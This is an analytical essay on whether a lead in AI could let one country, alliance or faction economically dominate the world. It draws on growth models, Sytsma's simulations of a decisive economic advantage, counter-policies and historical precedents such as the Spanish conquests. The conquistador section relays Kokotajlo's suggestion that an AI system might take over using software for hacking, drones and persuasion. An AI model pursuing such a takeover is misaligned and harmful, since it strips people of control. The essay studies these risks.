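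Davidson models the possibility with the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t). Y(t) is a country's output after t years, Y₀ is its initial output, and k sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. The growth rate at any moment is k times output, so a larger economy grows faster. This is Ord's equation for AI progress with r equal to 2, applied to a whole economy.

Suppose two countries share neither goods nor technology. One starts with an output of 60 and the other with 40, and k is 0.001 a year, so they initially grow at 6 and 4 per cent a year. After 10 years their outputs are 150 and 67, and the larger country has 69 per cent of the total. After 15 years their outputs are 600 and 100, and its share is 86 per cent. After 16.5 years they are 6,000 and 118, and its share is 98 per cent.

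The smaller country follows the same path as the larger one, always a little over eight years behind, so the gap in size between them widens when growth is faster.

The equation can't hold for much longer than this, because it makes the larger country's output infinite after 16.7 years. Energy, materials or the limits of technology would slow growth first. But a country could dominate with much less growth. Davidson considers a leader whose economy is 50 per cent larger than its rival's, which puts it 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of about 3 per cent. If both countries follow the same accelerating path until output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large as its rival's.

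### What trade would change

When countries trade, their economies grow together, so the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of any one member. The United States produces about 25 per cent of the world's output. If it cut itself off, the countries that produce the other 75 per cent could trade among themselves and outgrow it. To pull away alone, a country would first need more than half of the world's output.

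Davidson thinks a lead in AI could bring the United States that far. Britain's share of world output grew roughly eightfold between 1500 and 1900. If US output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce about 70 per cent of the world's total. With the same growth, China would go from 20 per cent to two-thirds. These figures show what the argument requires and are not predictions.

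An alliance might already be large enough. By Davidson's rounded figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce 50.5 per cent of the world's output, though they would lose that majority if Australia left.

But no country or alliance makes everything it needs. The most advanced chip factories, for instance, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level. A country that had more than half of world output would still have more than half, and rapid growth would soon make up the loss. He thinks a gradual withdrawal from trade is more plausible.

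Isolation would cost a country much less once its economy was growing very fast. If output doubled every year, the country would recover from such a fall in output in 19 months, but at 6 per cent growth it would need almost 19 years. Its government would therefore have good reason to keep trading until growth was very fast, and its trading partners would keep learning from it in the meantime.

Excluding outsiders would also set a precedent for some members of the winning bloc to exclude others, as in Davidson's example of 100 people. He thinks this would be less of a concern within a single country, because its government could stop one half of the economy from abandoning the other.

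### How fast others could copy

Davidson takes technological diffusion more seriously than any other objection. A leader has to discover things that its followers can copy. Copying helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States for long periods. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model that reasons at length before answering, it published a graph showing that performance improved with the computing power spent on each answer. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made such models much easier to reproduce. Rivals can also train their own models on the output of any model sold online, or buy a robot and take it apart.

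Companies would also spread the leader's technology by selling it, as Christiano expects. In Davidson's example, workers in Germany follow instructions from American AI to build advanced robots in existing factories. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so most of the new robots would be too, and they would build the next generation in the same countries. Banning these sales would cost American companies a lot of money and might send their customers to Chinese competitors. But other businesses in the buyer's country learn something about the technology from each sale, and the buyer doesn't pay for that.

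Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a deliberate, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He thinks this would most likely happen through an alliance that extends today's controls on AI chips. A small group that had seized power might also do it, because it could order an automated economy to refuse sales that would aid diffusion. He is unsure whether diffusion would keep the United States or its alliance below 90 per cent of world output.

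Kokotajlo replied that the leader might not have to block anything. In his 2019 essay on soft takeoff, he had argued that leaks and spying happen at human speed. Human engineers need months or years to take a product apart and copy it. If the leader's economy moved at 100 times the normal pace, it would make 50 years of progress in six months, and the copy would be obsolete before anyone could sell it. Spies would also struggle once AI systems did the research and no person knew the secrets.

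Davidson answered that the followers would have AI too, and that AI should speed up copying at least as much as invention, since a copier starts with more clues. Kokotajlo had in mind followers without comparable AI, while Davidson was thinking of countries that could buy or build it. Kokotajlo's later correction of his 2019 essay supports Davidson's argument, because it shows that a fixed stock of secrets keeps the leader ahead for less time as everyone speeds up.

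Davidson accepts that a six-month lead could matter enormously in an explosion as fast as the one in *AI 2027*. He guesses that it might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. But he expects rapid software progress to run out eventually, and the followers would then get AI about as good as the leader's. If building the robot economy took many more years, they could still catch up. Kokotajlo expects software progress and the growth of the robot economy to overlap, so the leader would already own most of the useful machines by the time the followers' AI was as good.

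If the runner-up were close behind, other companies would also have bargaining power. ASML, for example, could refuse the leader's terms and wait six months to deal with the runner-up. Kokotajlo thinks the leader could overcome this by hacking ASML, buying it or outbidding it for its suppliers. Davidson thinks replacing ASML would still take many months, because it keeps important data offline and its employees carry much of the knowledge in their heads. If the leader could sabotage its rivals for years, as Davidson concedes it might, waiting would no longer help ASML.

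### A model of a self-reinforcing lead

Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about the relative speed of several processes. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, puts these processes into one model of a leading bloc and a follower. It defines a decisive economic advantage as a situation in which economic feedback widens a lead until a rival can no longer contest it. Whether a lead is decisive therefore depends on whether it feeds its own growth or fades, rather than on its size.

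The model tracks up to four gaps. The technology gap, x, measures how much better the leader's AI is. The deployment gap, z, measures how much more widely the leader uses AI. The hardware gap covers the chips, data centres and energy that AI runs on, and the capital gap covers other machines and buildings. Sytsma measures them all in logarithms, so 0 means equality, 0.7 a twofold lead and 1.4 a fourfold lead.

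In the simplest case, hardware is plentiful and investment responds at once. The income gap is then x + z. After the leader's initial advantage has ended, two equations describe what happens next (with the symbols simplified):

dx/dt = ax + bz

dz/dt = cx + sz

The number a measures how the technology gap changes by itself. It is negative if copying closes the gap, but can be positive if better AI helps the leader build still better AI, as in an intelligence explosion. The number b measures how much a bloc's AI improves through use, and c measures how much better AI increases use. The number s is negative because followers imitate the leader's uses of AI and the leader's own market eventually fills up.

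If a is positive, the lead grows. If a is negative, the lead can still grow when b × c is greater than a × s, meaning that learning and wider use reinforce each other faster than copying shrinks the lead.

For example, suppose a and s are both −0.2, the leader's income is twice the follower's, and technology and deployment contribute equally to that lead. If b and c are both 0.1, the ratio of their incomes falls to 1.4 after seven years and 1.2 after 14. If b and c are both 0.3 and the follower copies just as fast, the ratio rises to 4 after seven years and about 16 after 14.

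Sytsma calls this loop a flywheel. In one of his illustrative cases, it produces a huge income gap even though AI is no more productive than a person and each gap would fade quickly on its own.

Hardware shortages limit how widely the leader can use its AI, but they don't necessarily help the follower, because the leader can spend its higher income on more chips and data centres. Whether the lead then keeps growing depends on how strongly income feeds back into hardware. Sytsma equates a feedback strength of 0.1 with a wartime effort costing 10 per cent of GDP. At that strength, if the technology and hardware gaps would each otherwise fade by 20 per cent a year, the lead grows whenever b is above 0.2. At a strength of 0.01, or about 1 per cent of GDP, b would have to exceed 3.8, and the largest value Sytsma considers is 1.

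In late 2025, the world was spending about $410 billion a year on cloud infrastructure, a few tenths of a per cent of world output. Without an intelligence explosion, achieving dominance through hardware would require far more investment than that.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, drawing the values at random from wide ranges. The leader got a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, during which factors outside the model boosted its technology, deployment and hardware. That boost then faded. Investment responded quickly to higher productivity in half of the simulations and slowly in the other half.

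| Head start | Lead fades (fast investment) | Lead grows, but stays below 100-fold (fast investment) | Lead reaches 100-fold (fast investment) | Lead reaches 100-fold (slow investment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

A longer head start hardly changed how often the lead faded, but it made a growing lead more likely to become extreme. A 100-fold income gap after 20 years means that the leader's growth rate was about 26 percentage points higher throughout. In simulations where the lead grew but stayed below 100-fold, the leader's income was on average only 30 per cent higher at the end.

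These percentages depend on the range Sytsma chose for a, and are not probabilities. Sytsma drew a from −0.30 to 0.50, with every value equally likely, so about 62.5 per cent of the simulations started with a positive a, and in all of those the lead was bound to grow. With a range of −0.50 to 0.30, most simulations would have started with a negative a.

Sytsma calculates the upper limit of that range from several estimates. AI software has recently doubled in efficiency about every six months, and he assumes that automated research would make this progress four times as fast. He then assumes that half of the gain matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of it survives copying by the follower. This gives about 0.53, which he rounds down. Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about the copying assumption, which is not based on any measurement.

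Whether the gap reached 100-fold depended largely on the sign of a. It did so in about 78 per cent of the simulations where a was positive (1,942), compared with about 5 per cent of the others (82). Dominance was therefore rare without an intelligence explosion, though Sytsma is right that it doesn't require one. Of the 82 simulations that reached the gap without a positive a, 80 did so through reinvestment in hardware and only two through the flywheel alone, because a leader that deployed AI widely usually ran short of chips.

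The explosive cases took about ten years on average to reach the 100-fold gap, and the others generally took longer. So in this model, even the rivals of an economy with self-improving AI had several years before falling that far behind, though a military attack could come much sooner.

### Whether a follower could stop it

Sytsma then tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. For comparison, American output is now about 1.25 times China's on Davidson's figures. One policy, "full-stack denial", combines tight controls on advanced computing with restrictions on the supply chains the leader needs to expand. Another, "ecosystem containment", is meant to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, for example through technical standards and rules on government purchasing. The table shows how many of the 100-fold gaps each policy prevented within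 the 20 years.

| Policy | Strength | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial failed to prevent a 100-fold gap, it delayed the gap by about 1.3 years in the explosive cases and 6.9 years in the others. Acting before the gap reached fivefold helped most in the explosive cases, where strong denial could prevent about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps if it began early enough.

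Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The explosive cases support this better than the others. Without an explosion, strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points, while a weak policy failed more than two-thirds of the time. There were only about 80 such cases, so the exact percentages mean little.

Sytsma's assumptions also explain much of why denial fails against an explosion. His strong version of denial lowers a by only 0.06, so a leader with an a of 0.3 would still have 0.24, and its lead would keep growing. He does not test measures that would stop automated research altogether, such as the sabotage that supporters of MAIM have in mind. He also does not model retaliation, although a leader five times as rich as its attacker would have many ways to hit back.

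The result may also depend on the model's assumptions that AI can fully replace human labour, works reliably and stays under control. Sytsma finds that if people remained partly necessary, a decisive advantage could still arise, but on a different timetable. The model also assumes that both blocs make the same single product, which rules out a monopoly like ASML's on something the other bloc needs.

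The strength of each feedback also stays constant over the 20 years. In reality, a follower might copy more eagerly the further it fell behind. Sytsma acknowledges that the gap could then become very large but remain limited, instead of growing forever.

He does not claim that a decisive economic advantage would bring political control, and a much poorer state with nuclear weapons might still be able to resist it.

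### How AI spreads now

So far, followers have stayed close to the leading AI companies, with both China and Europe within about a year of them on the 2025 estimates given earlier. DeepSeek also released R1 for anyone to download, which passed its techniques on to others. But these lags come from a period when people still did most of the research and companies sold access to their best models. An intelligence explosion could end both conditions, particularly if a company found its newest model more valuable for research than for sale.

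In a fast takeoff, the gap in capability can grow even if the follower stays the same number of months behind. If AI capability began to double every month instead of every six months, a follower six months behind would have to cut its lag to one month to keep the gap at twofold.

A follower that stole a model's weights would still lack the leader's experience of using the model. Suppose the follower in the earlier example, with b and c at 0.3, closes the technology gap by stealing the leader's best model. The income gap soon falls from twofold towards 1.4-fold. But the leader still uses AI more widely and keeps learning from that use, so the gap returns to twofold after about seven years. A follower that stole the newest model every year would do much better, and the lead would shrink. It therefore matters more that AI companies stay secure over time than that they prevent any one theft.

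In Sytsma's equations, controls on chip exports would make the hardware gap fade more slowly. They differ from the denial policies in his simulations because the United States is the leader and uses them to hold back a follower. Suppose the technology gap fades by 20 per cent a year, hardware is scarce and the feedback from income to hardware is 0.05. If the hardware gap also fades by 20 per cent a year, the lead grows only when b is above 0.6. If chip controls halve the rate at which the hardware gap fades, that threshold falls to 0.2. Chip controls could therefore turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, even if every new idea still reached the follower.

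Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports. Davidson also expects that as China builds its own chip industry, it will benefit from the innovations of TSMC, Taiwan's leading chip maker. A country that is behind and can't buy foreign chips has a strong reason to fund its own industry.

The leader can benefit both from selling AI and from withholding it, which makes a consistent policy difficult. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) points out that companies' commercial incentives will probably strongly affect how AI spreads. It counts an advantage in both the development and the global diffusion of AI among America's national security interests. A government that wanted the world to rely on American AI would have to let companies sell it, and would lose some control over who learned from it.

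A follower could also fall behind by choice. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compared economies that let AI agents work autonomously with economies that used AI only as a tool. Where AI agents made up at least 90 per cent of the research workforce, growth was at least 25 percentage points higher by 2045. Partial use of agents brought much smaller gains. A country with good reasons for caution might therefore lose ground to a rival with the same models, which would make an agreement to go slowly together more attractive than going slowly alone.

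### Signs that a lead has begun to feed itself

A lead that grows for a few months is weak evidence that it will keep growing. In Sytsma's illustrative cases, the leader gets a six-month head start, and during that time the leads that later collapse look the same as those that later grow explosively. He therefore recommends tracking the feedback loops, especially how fast AI use is expanding, how much of the resulting income goes into hardware, and how much AI improves through use.

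The clearest sign of the technology loop would be how much the follower's lag fell as progress accelerated. If AI capability began to double twice as fast but the follower took just as long to match each new model, the gap in capability would widen despite copying. The comparison would have to include models that companies use only internally. A leader could sell a six-month-old system while using its newest one for research, and published test scores would then make the race look closer than it was.

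Governments would also need to check whether the leader kept accelerating while its computing power and research budget stayed about the same, because investors could have sped up its progress by paying for more chips. To measure how much a model learns through use, a company could compare a version trained with customer data to one trained without it.

For the hardware loop, the useful figure is the share of its AI income that each bloc spends on new chips, data centres and power stations. A surge in spending financed by debt or investors' hopes would not be the same feedback, though it could give the leader the head start that began it. National income figures would come too late to help much. By the time they showed a fivefold gap, even the strong denial policy would keep only about one in nine of the explosive cases from reaching a 100-fold gap.

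## What past shifts of power show

Nobody has lived through the arrival of superintelligence, but people have often gained sudden advantages over one another. Four of these cases resemble different forecasts of the transition to superintelligence.

| Case | Advantage | Competitors | What others did | How long the result lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas, from 1519 | Steel, horses and guns, in very small numbers | Spaniards, their local allies and the two empires | Some joined the Spaniards, others fought them | About three centuries |
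| British industrialisation, from about 1760 | Large, but a century in the making | European states, the United States, later Japan | Copied British methods | Several decades of clear leadership |
| American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949 | Sudden and enormous, but with few bombs | The Soviet Union | Spied, and built its own bomb | Four years |
| Russia after 1991 | Inside access to state property | Managers, bankers, gangs and officials | Bargained, fought and later used the state to take assets back | Less than a decade for the bankers' political power |

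### The Spanish conquests

In April 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its capital, Tenochtitlan. The city fell in August 1521. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire with 168 soldiers and took its emperor, Atahualpa, hostage at their first meeting.

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, concludes from these conquests that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world with only a modest advantage. Cortés knew almost nothing about Mexico when he arrived. He also had to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own that came to arrest him. His weapons were better than the Aztecs', but Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment and training could have conquered the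 country. He thinks the Spaniards were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had more experience meeting and conquering unfamiliar peoples. By analogy, an AI system might be able to take over without new physical technology, using only better software for drones, hacking, military intelligence and persuasion.

Most of the soldiers who defeated the Aztecs were not Spanish. By Kokotajlo's figures, about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors took part in the final assault. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight recent histories and considers it misleading to ask how so few Spaniards defeated such large empires. In one of these histories, Stefan Rinke treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the culmination of a larger war among the peoples of the region. The Tlaxcalans and others wanted to overthrow the Aztecs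 for their own reasons. Matthew Restall, who wrote another, now regrets calling them "native allies", because local leaders often started the alliances themselves.

Kokotajlo himself later gave a similar account in a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. He describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which a small force wins a battle, gains allies and uses them to win the next one. The size of the original force is then a poor guide to how much it can conquer. But the process depends on people who would rather join the newcomer than unite against it, and the conquistadors found them among the Aztecs' many enemies.

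Disease also helped the Spaniards, though historians disagree about how much. Smallpox reached the Mexican coast in spring 1520 with the force sent to arrest Cortés, and it reached Tenochtitlan that autumn. The historian Francis Brooks has argued that the outbreak was mild. *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (McCaa, 1994) checks his claims against a wide range of Spanish and Aztec sources and rejects them. It concludes that the death rate was well above that of European outbreaks but below the one half given in one well-known account.

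Smallpox killed people on both sides, so its political effects may have hurt the Aztecs more than the loss of soldiers. It killed Cuitlahuac, who had driven the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan and had ruled the Aztecs for only 80 days. His young successor had no time to secure the loyalty of subject towns, and Cortés won them over or defeated them one by one. Some of Cortés's allies lost their rulers too, but they asked him to help choose new ones, which increased his influence.

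The order of events helps separate the causes of Cortés's victory. He entered the Aztec capital, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him before smallpox reached the city. The Aztecs then rebelled and drove him out, inflicting heavy losses. Steel, horses and cunning were therefore enough to get him into the city but not to keep him there. He won only after he gathered a much larger alliance and the epidemic weakened his enemies, so nobody can tell whether the alliance alone would have been enough.

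In Peru, disease weakened the Inca Empire before the Spaniards arrived. According to lecture notes from the University of Warwick, smallpox killed the emperor Huayna Capac, and his sons then fought over the succession. The Archaeological Institute of America's *Chronology of the Conquest* (1999) lists exhaustion after five years of civil war among the reasons for Pizarro's success. The others include his weapons, horses and local allies, and the capture of Atahualpa, which left the Incas without a working leadership. The chronology gives disease most weight in explaining how the Spaniards kept the region. By one estimate, the population fell from 12 million to about 670,000 within a century.

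Critics persuaded Kokotajlo to add that such conquests might be possible only in times of chaos and disruption. He withdrew this caveat after reading three long histories. His best evidence against it is the campaigns of Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand soldiers. Neither plague nor civil war helped him, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did.

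But Albuquerque took ports, while Cortés and Pizarro took whole empires. In *Myths of military revolution*, the political scientist J. C. Sharman argues that before the Industrial Revolution Europeans expanded mainly by finding local allies and deferring to powerful states outside Europe. According to a New York Journal of Books review of his book *Empires of the Weak*, Europeans also knew they stood little chance against the far larger armies of the Asian empires. This suggests that Kokotajlo should have kept the caveat. A small force could win valuable trading posts from stable states with similar weapons, but it overthrew empires only where disease and internal conflict had weakened them.

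The famous victories also attract more attention than the failures. Kokotajlo guesses that half a dozen to a dozen other expeditions wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Dyck's review describes two better-documented failures. Pedro de Alvarado, one of Cortés's captains, tried to seize the northern Inca lands in 1534. He lost many of his people in the snow of the Andes and found that a rival Spaniard had arrived first. The Welsers, a German banking family, governed Venezuela for only 28 years.

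Even the successful conquests took much longer than the usual dates suggest. The Incas captured Spanish horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder, and the last independent Inca stronghold held out until 1572. In Guatemala, the Kaqchikel people first helped the Spaniards and then rebelled against them. Spanish rule nevertheless lasted until the early nineteenth century. The conquerors took over the taxes and labour services that the old empires had imposed, and they broke many of their promises to their allies.

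### British industrialisation

Britain's advantage was larger than Spain's, but it grew slowly. Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* puts Britain's share of world manufacturing at 1.9 per cent in 1750, 4.3 per cent in 1800 and 22.9 per cent in 1880, which means it doubled about every 36 years on average. Britain's share of total output, including farming and services, was only about 9 per cent in 1870, according to the economic historian Angus Maddison. Davidson thinks a country would need to produce roughly half of the world's output to outgrow everyone else by itself, and Britain was far below that even at its height.

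Britain's industrial lead let it dominate countries without modern industry, but not the United States or the other great powers of Europe. The East India Company had already conquered much of India before factories transformed the British economy, and most of its soldiers were Indian. Industrial weapons later made conquest much easier. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British and Egyptian army with machine guns and modern artillery killed about 10,000 people and lost about 50 soldiers. By the early twentieth century, the British Empire covered about a quarter of the world's land.

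India's share of world manufacturing fell from 24.5 per cent in 1750 to 1.7 per cent in 1900, and China's fell from 32.8 to 6.2 per cent. Part of the fall came from growth elsewhere, but industry per person also shrank in both countries. Macmillan's *A History of Western Society* uses an index in which British industrialisation per person in 1900 equals 100. On that scale, India fell from 7 in 1750 to 1 in 1900, and China from 8 to 3.

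Britain's rivals responded mostly by copying. The British government tried to stop them with a ban on skilled mechanics emigrating, which lasted until 1825, and a ban on exporting textile machinery, which lasted until 1843. According to the same Macmillan textbook, William Cockerill, a carpenter from Lancashire, began building cotton-spinning equipment in Belgium in 1799, and his son John set up a large industrial enterprise there in 1817. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) finds from government records that the bans became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce, despite officials' ingenious efforts.

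The bans also worked against each other. In UK Parliament's *exportation of machinery*, the record of a debate in 1826, a member complains that British firms had £20,000 worth of orders for machinery they were not allowed to export. Meanwhile, skilled workers were going abroad to build the same machines for foreign customers. The ban on exporting machines had driven away the people who knew how to make them. Restricting exports of AI hardware today would carry a similar risk, though an advanced chip factory is much harder to reproduce than a spinning machine.

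By 1900 the United States had overtaken Britain, with 23.6 per cent of world manufacturing to Britain's 18.5 per cent, while Germany had reached 13.2 per cent. Historians have often said that Germany overtook Britain before the First World War, a view that Broadberry (2007) connects with Alexander Gerschenkron and David Landes, among others. Whether it did depends on the measure. A separate set of figures, in Modern History Sourcebook's *Tables Illustrating the Spread of Industrialization*, gives Germany 15.7 per cent of world manufacturing in 1913 and Britain 14 per cent. But Germany had many more people, and its index of industrialisation per person was 85, behind Britain at 115 and the United States at 126.

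Japan's share of world manufacturing output was 2.4 per cent in 1900, lower than in 1750. Yet Japan had avoided colonisation, and in 1905 it defeated Russia. It had adopted foreign weapons and methods, reorganised its army and government, and set up a state laboratory to do research for its companies. A country can therefore secure its independence long before it catches up economically, if it has enough time to copy what matters most for defence. Japan had about half a century between the arrival of American warships in 1853 and its victory over Russia.

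### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States gained its nuclear advantage suddenly. It tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and used two more to destroy Hiroshima and Nagasaki the following month. No other country had an atomic bomb until the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949.

The American monopoly on atomic bombs was less useful than it sounds because the United States had few of them. According to declassified figures, it had 2 at the end of 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. They did not think it would force the Soviet Union to surrender, or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

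Soviet leaders kept competing with the United States while it alone had the atomic bomb. They tightened their control over Eastern Europe, supported a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year.

Governments also tried to negotiate. Under the Baruch Plan of June 1946, an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work, from uranium mines to reactors, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of violators. The United States would have given up its bombs only once these controls were working. The Soviet government proposed that countries ban and destroy nuclear weapons first and settle the controls afterwards. Each side wanted the other to take the larger risk first. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went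 no further.

Some prominent people suggested a harsher solution. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy an unfriendly country's ability to make atomic bombs before it became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet atomic test, the American navy secretary, Francis Matthews, proposed starting a war to compel peace, but President Truman's administration disowned the speech.

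The United States had several reasons not to start a preventive war. It had too few bombs to be confident of winning, and it had cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947. The Soviet Union would probably have responded by invading America's European allies. Many Americans would have found a surprise attack repugnant, as a major review of American strategy noted in 1950. American leaders also thought they had more time. In July 1949 the CIA thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one less than two months later.

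This episode, often described as restraint by a dominant power, is a weak test of what a government would do with a decisive advantage. Moral objections did carry some weight, but an attack might well have failed. A state whose superintelligence could disarm its rivals with little risk or loss would be more tempted to attack. The intelligence failure is more directly relevant, because a leader that overestimates its lead may feel less pressure to attack but may also put off negotiations until the lead has gone.

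Spying shortened the American monopoly on the atomic bomb. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed details of the American design to Moscow, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy. The historian David Holloway concludes that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without this help. Later leads did not last long either. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested one with a comparable two-stage design three years later.

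### Russia after 1991

The Soviet state owned nearly all industry. When it collapsed, nobody knew who would own the factories, mines and oilfields, or whether courts would protect the new owners. People in Russia were competing for existing property rather than a new technology, but similar uncertainty could arise over resources in space or over an economy in which machines had suddenly become much more valuable.

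From October 1992 the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles, which people could exchange for shares in state companies. The reformers moved quickly to create millions of owners before their opponents could restore state control. But the companies' own managers and workers had a large advantage. At most firms they chose an option that let them buy 51 per cent of the shares cheaply, and managers often ended up in control. Many other citizens sold their vouchers for cash after inflation had destroyed their savings. At the prices paid in the voucher auctions, all of Russian industry was worth less than $12 billion, according to Maxim Boycko, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, economists who had worked on the programme.

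A few bankers acquired some of the best remaining companies through a scheme called loans-for-shares. In late 1995 the government borrowed money from their banks and gave them shares in about a dozen large companies as security. The banks organised the auctions for these shares, often won, and kept control of the companies when the government did not repay. Mikhail Khodorkovsky's group acquired most of the oil company Yukos for about $300 million, and the stock market soon valued the company at several billion. The scheme also gave the bankers a strong reason to help President Boris Yeltsin win the 1996 election, since a communist government might have taken the shares back.

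The political scientist Daniel Treisman argued in 2010 that Russia's loans-for-shares scheme mattered less than its reputation suggests. Former Soviet managers had acquired more of the country's industry than the bankers who took part in the scheme, and some of the bankers' companies became much more productive. The larger lesson may therefore come from the managers, who didn't need great wealth at the start because they already ran the assets when the rules disappeared. The people who ran AI systems and data centres during a sudden transition would be in a similar position.

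Because Russian courts were unreliable, many businesses paid gangs, or private security firms staffed by former police and KGB officers, to protect their property and collect their debts. The sociologist Vadim Volkov calls the people who sold these services "violent entrepreneurs" because they made a business of their ability to use force. Russia's murder rate more than doubled between 1990 and 1994, though disputes over property account for only part of the rise.

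Russia's official output fell by about 40 per cent between 1991 and 1998. This probably overstates the loss, because Soviet factories had made many goods that nobody wanted and many new businesses hid their income. Privatisation was only one possible cause of the fall, alongside the end of central planning and the break-up of Soviet trade. Still, the case shows that an economy can shrink while a few people become extremely rich. In most forecasts about AI, by contrast, output grows very quickly.

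The bankers' political power lasted less than a decade. Vladimir Putin became president in 2000, and the authorities arrested Khodorkovsky in 2003. The state oil company Rosneft acquired Yukos's main production business, and state-controlled Gazprom bought another large oil company, Sibneft, in 2005. The owners' wealth depended on the people who controlled the police and the courts, and many other wealthy owners kept their companies as long as they did not challenge the government.

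### How often rising powers go to war

Some scholars have tried to count how often a shift in power leads to war, which individual cases cannot show. In *Destined for War* (2017), the political scientist Graham Allison identified 16 cases in the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and reported that 12 of them ended in war. He calls this danger the Thucydides Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on the rise of Athens and the fear it caused in Sparta.

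Power-transition theory, an older approach proposed by A. F. K. Organski in 1958, holds that war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger becomes about as strong as the dominant state. In this theory the danger comes mainly from the rising state, whereas in a preventive war the declining state attacks first. Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the idea in *The War Ledger* (1980) on major powers since 1860. They found that the largest wars came when one power was overtaking another, but only about half of these cases led to war.

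Allison's 75 per cent is much less precise than it looks. Even if his cases were a random sample of independent events, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 48 to 93 per cent. The cases are also not independent. For example, he counts Germany's challenges before the First and Second World Wars as separate cases.

Steve Chan and other political scientists have also criticised how Allison chose and classified his cases. Allison treats Japan as the rising power in the Pacific war, but in 1941 its economy was only a fraction of the size of America's. German leaders in 1914 were worried about Russia's growing strength, so it is not obvious that Germany should count as the rising power. Allison includes Germany's rise within Europe since the 1990s as a peaceful case, although Germany, Britain and France are allies. He leaves out Japan's peaceful rise after 1945 to become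 the world's second-largest economy, which also took place within an alliance. Adding eight peaceful cases would reduce the share that ended in war to half.

The dates of the cases matter more for AI than the overall percentage does. Twelve of the 14 cases from before the first use of nuclear weapons in war led to war. Neither of the two later cases, the Cold War and the recent rise of Germany, has. Two cases cannot prove that nuclear deterrence prevented war, particularly when one of them involves allies. But if deterrence did prevent war and AI undermined it, the older cases would become a better guide again.

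### How far the cases carry over

The four cases are better evidence of how people use an advantage than of how long a superintelligent state's lead would last. The Spaniards gained power by recruiting their enemies' enemies, and the East India Company conquered India with Indian soldiers. A government or faction with better AI might likewise begin by offering to help others. Its rivals would be easiest to divide if they were already in a crisis, and rapid economic upheaval could cause one.

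The four years of the American nuclear monopoly can't easily be converted into a time scale for AI, because the monopoly depended on several processes that AI might speed up by different amounts. The United States had to produce enough bombs to matter, while the Soviet Union had to steal designs, mine uranium and build reactors. If AI made everything ten times faster, a similar monopoly would last about five months. If it sped up weapons production more than copying, the leader would have a better chance of using its monopoly than the United States had. If it sped up copying more, the monopoly might end before the leader could use it.

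Famous cases are also a biased sample, because people write far more about an advantage that changed the world than about one that came to nothing. Suppose that 100 groups gained similar leads and five of them achieved lasting dominance. If historians wrote about all five, but about only five of the other 95, a reader would conclude that half of such leads end in dominance, when the true figure is 5 per cent. This is a reason to distrust any estimate based on Cortés or Britain's rise.

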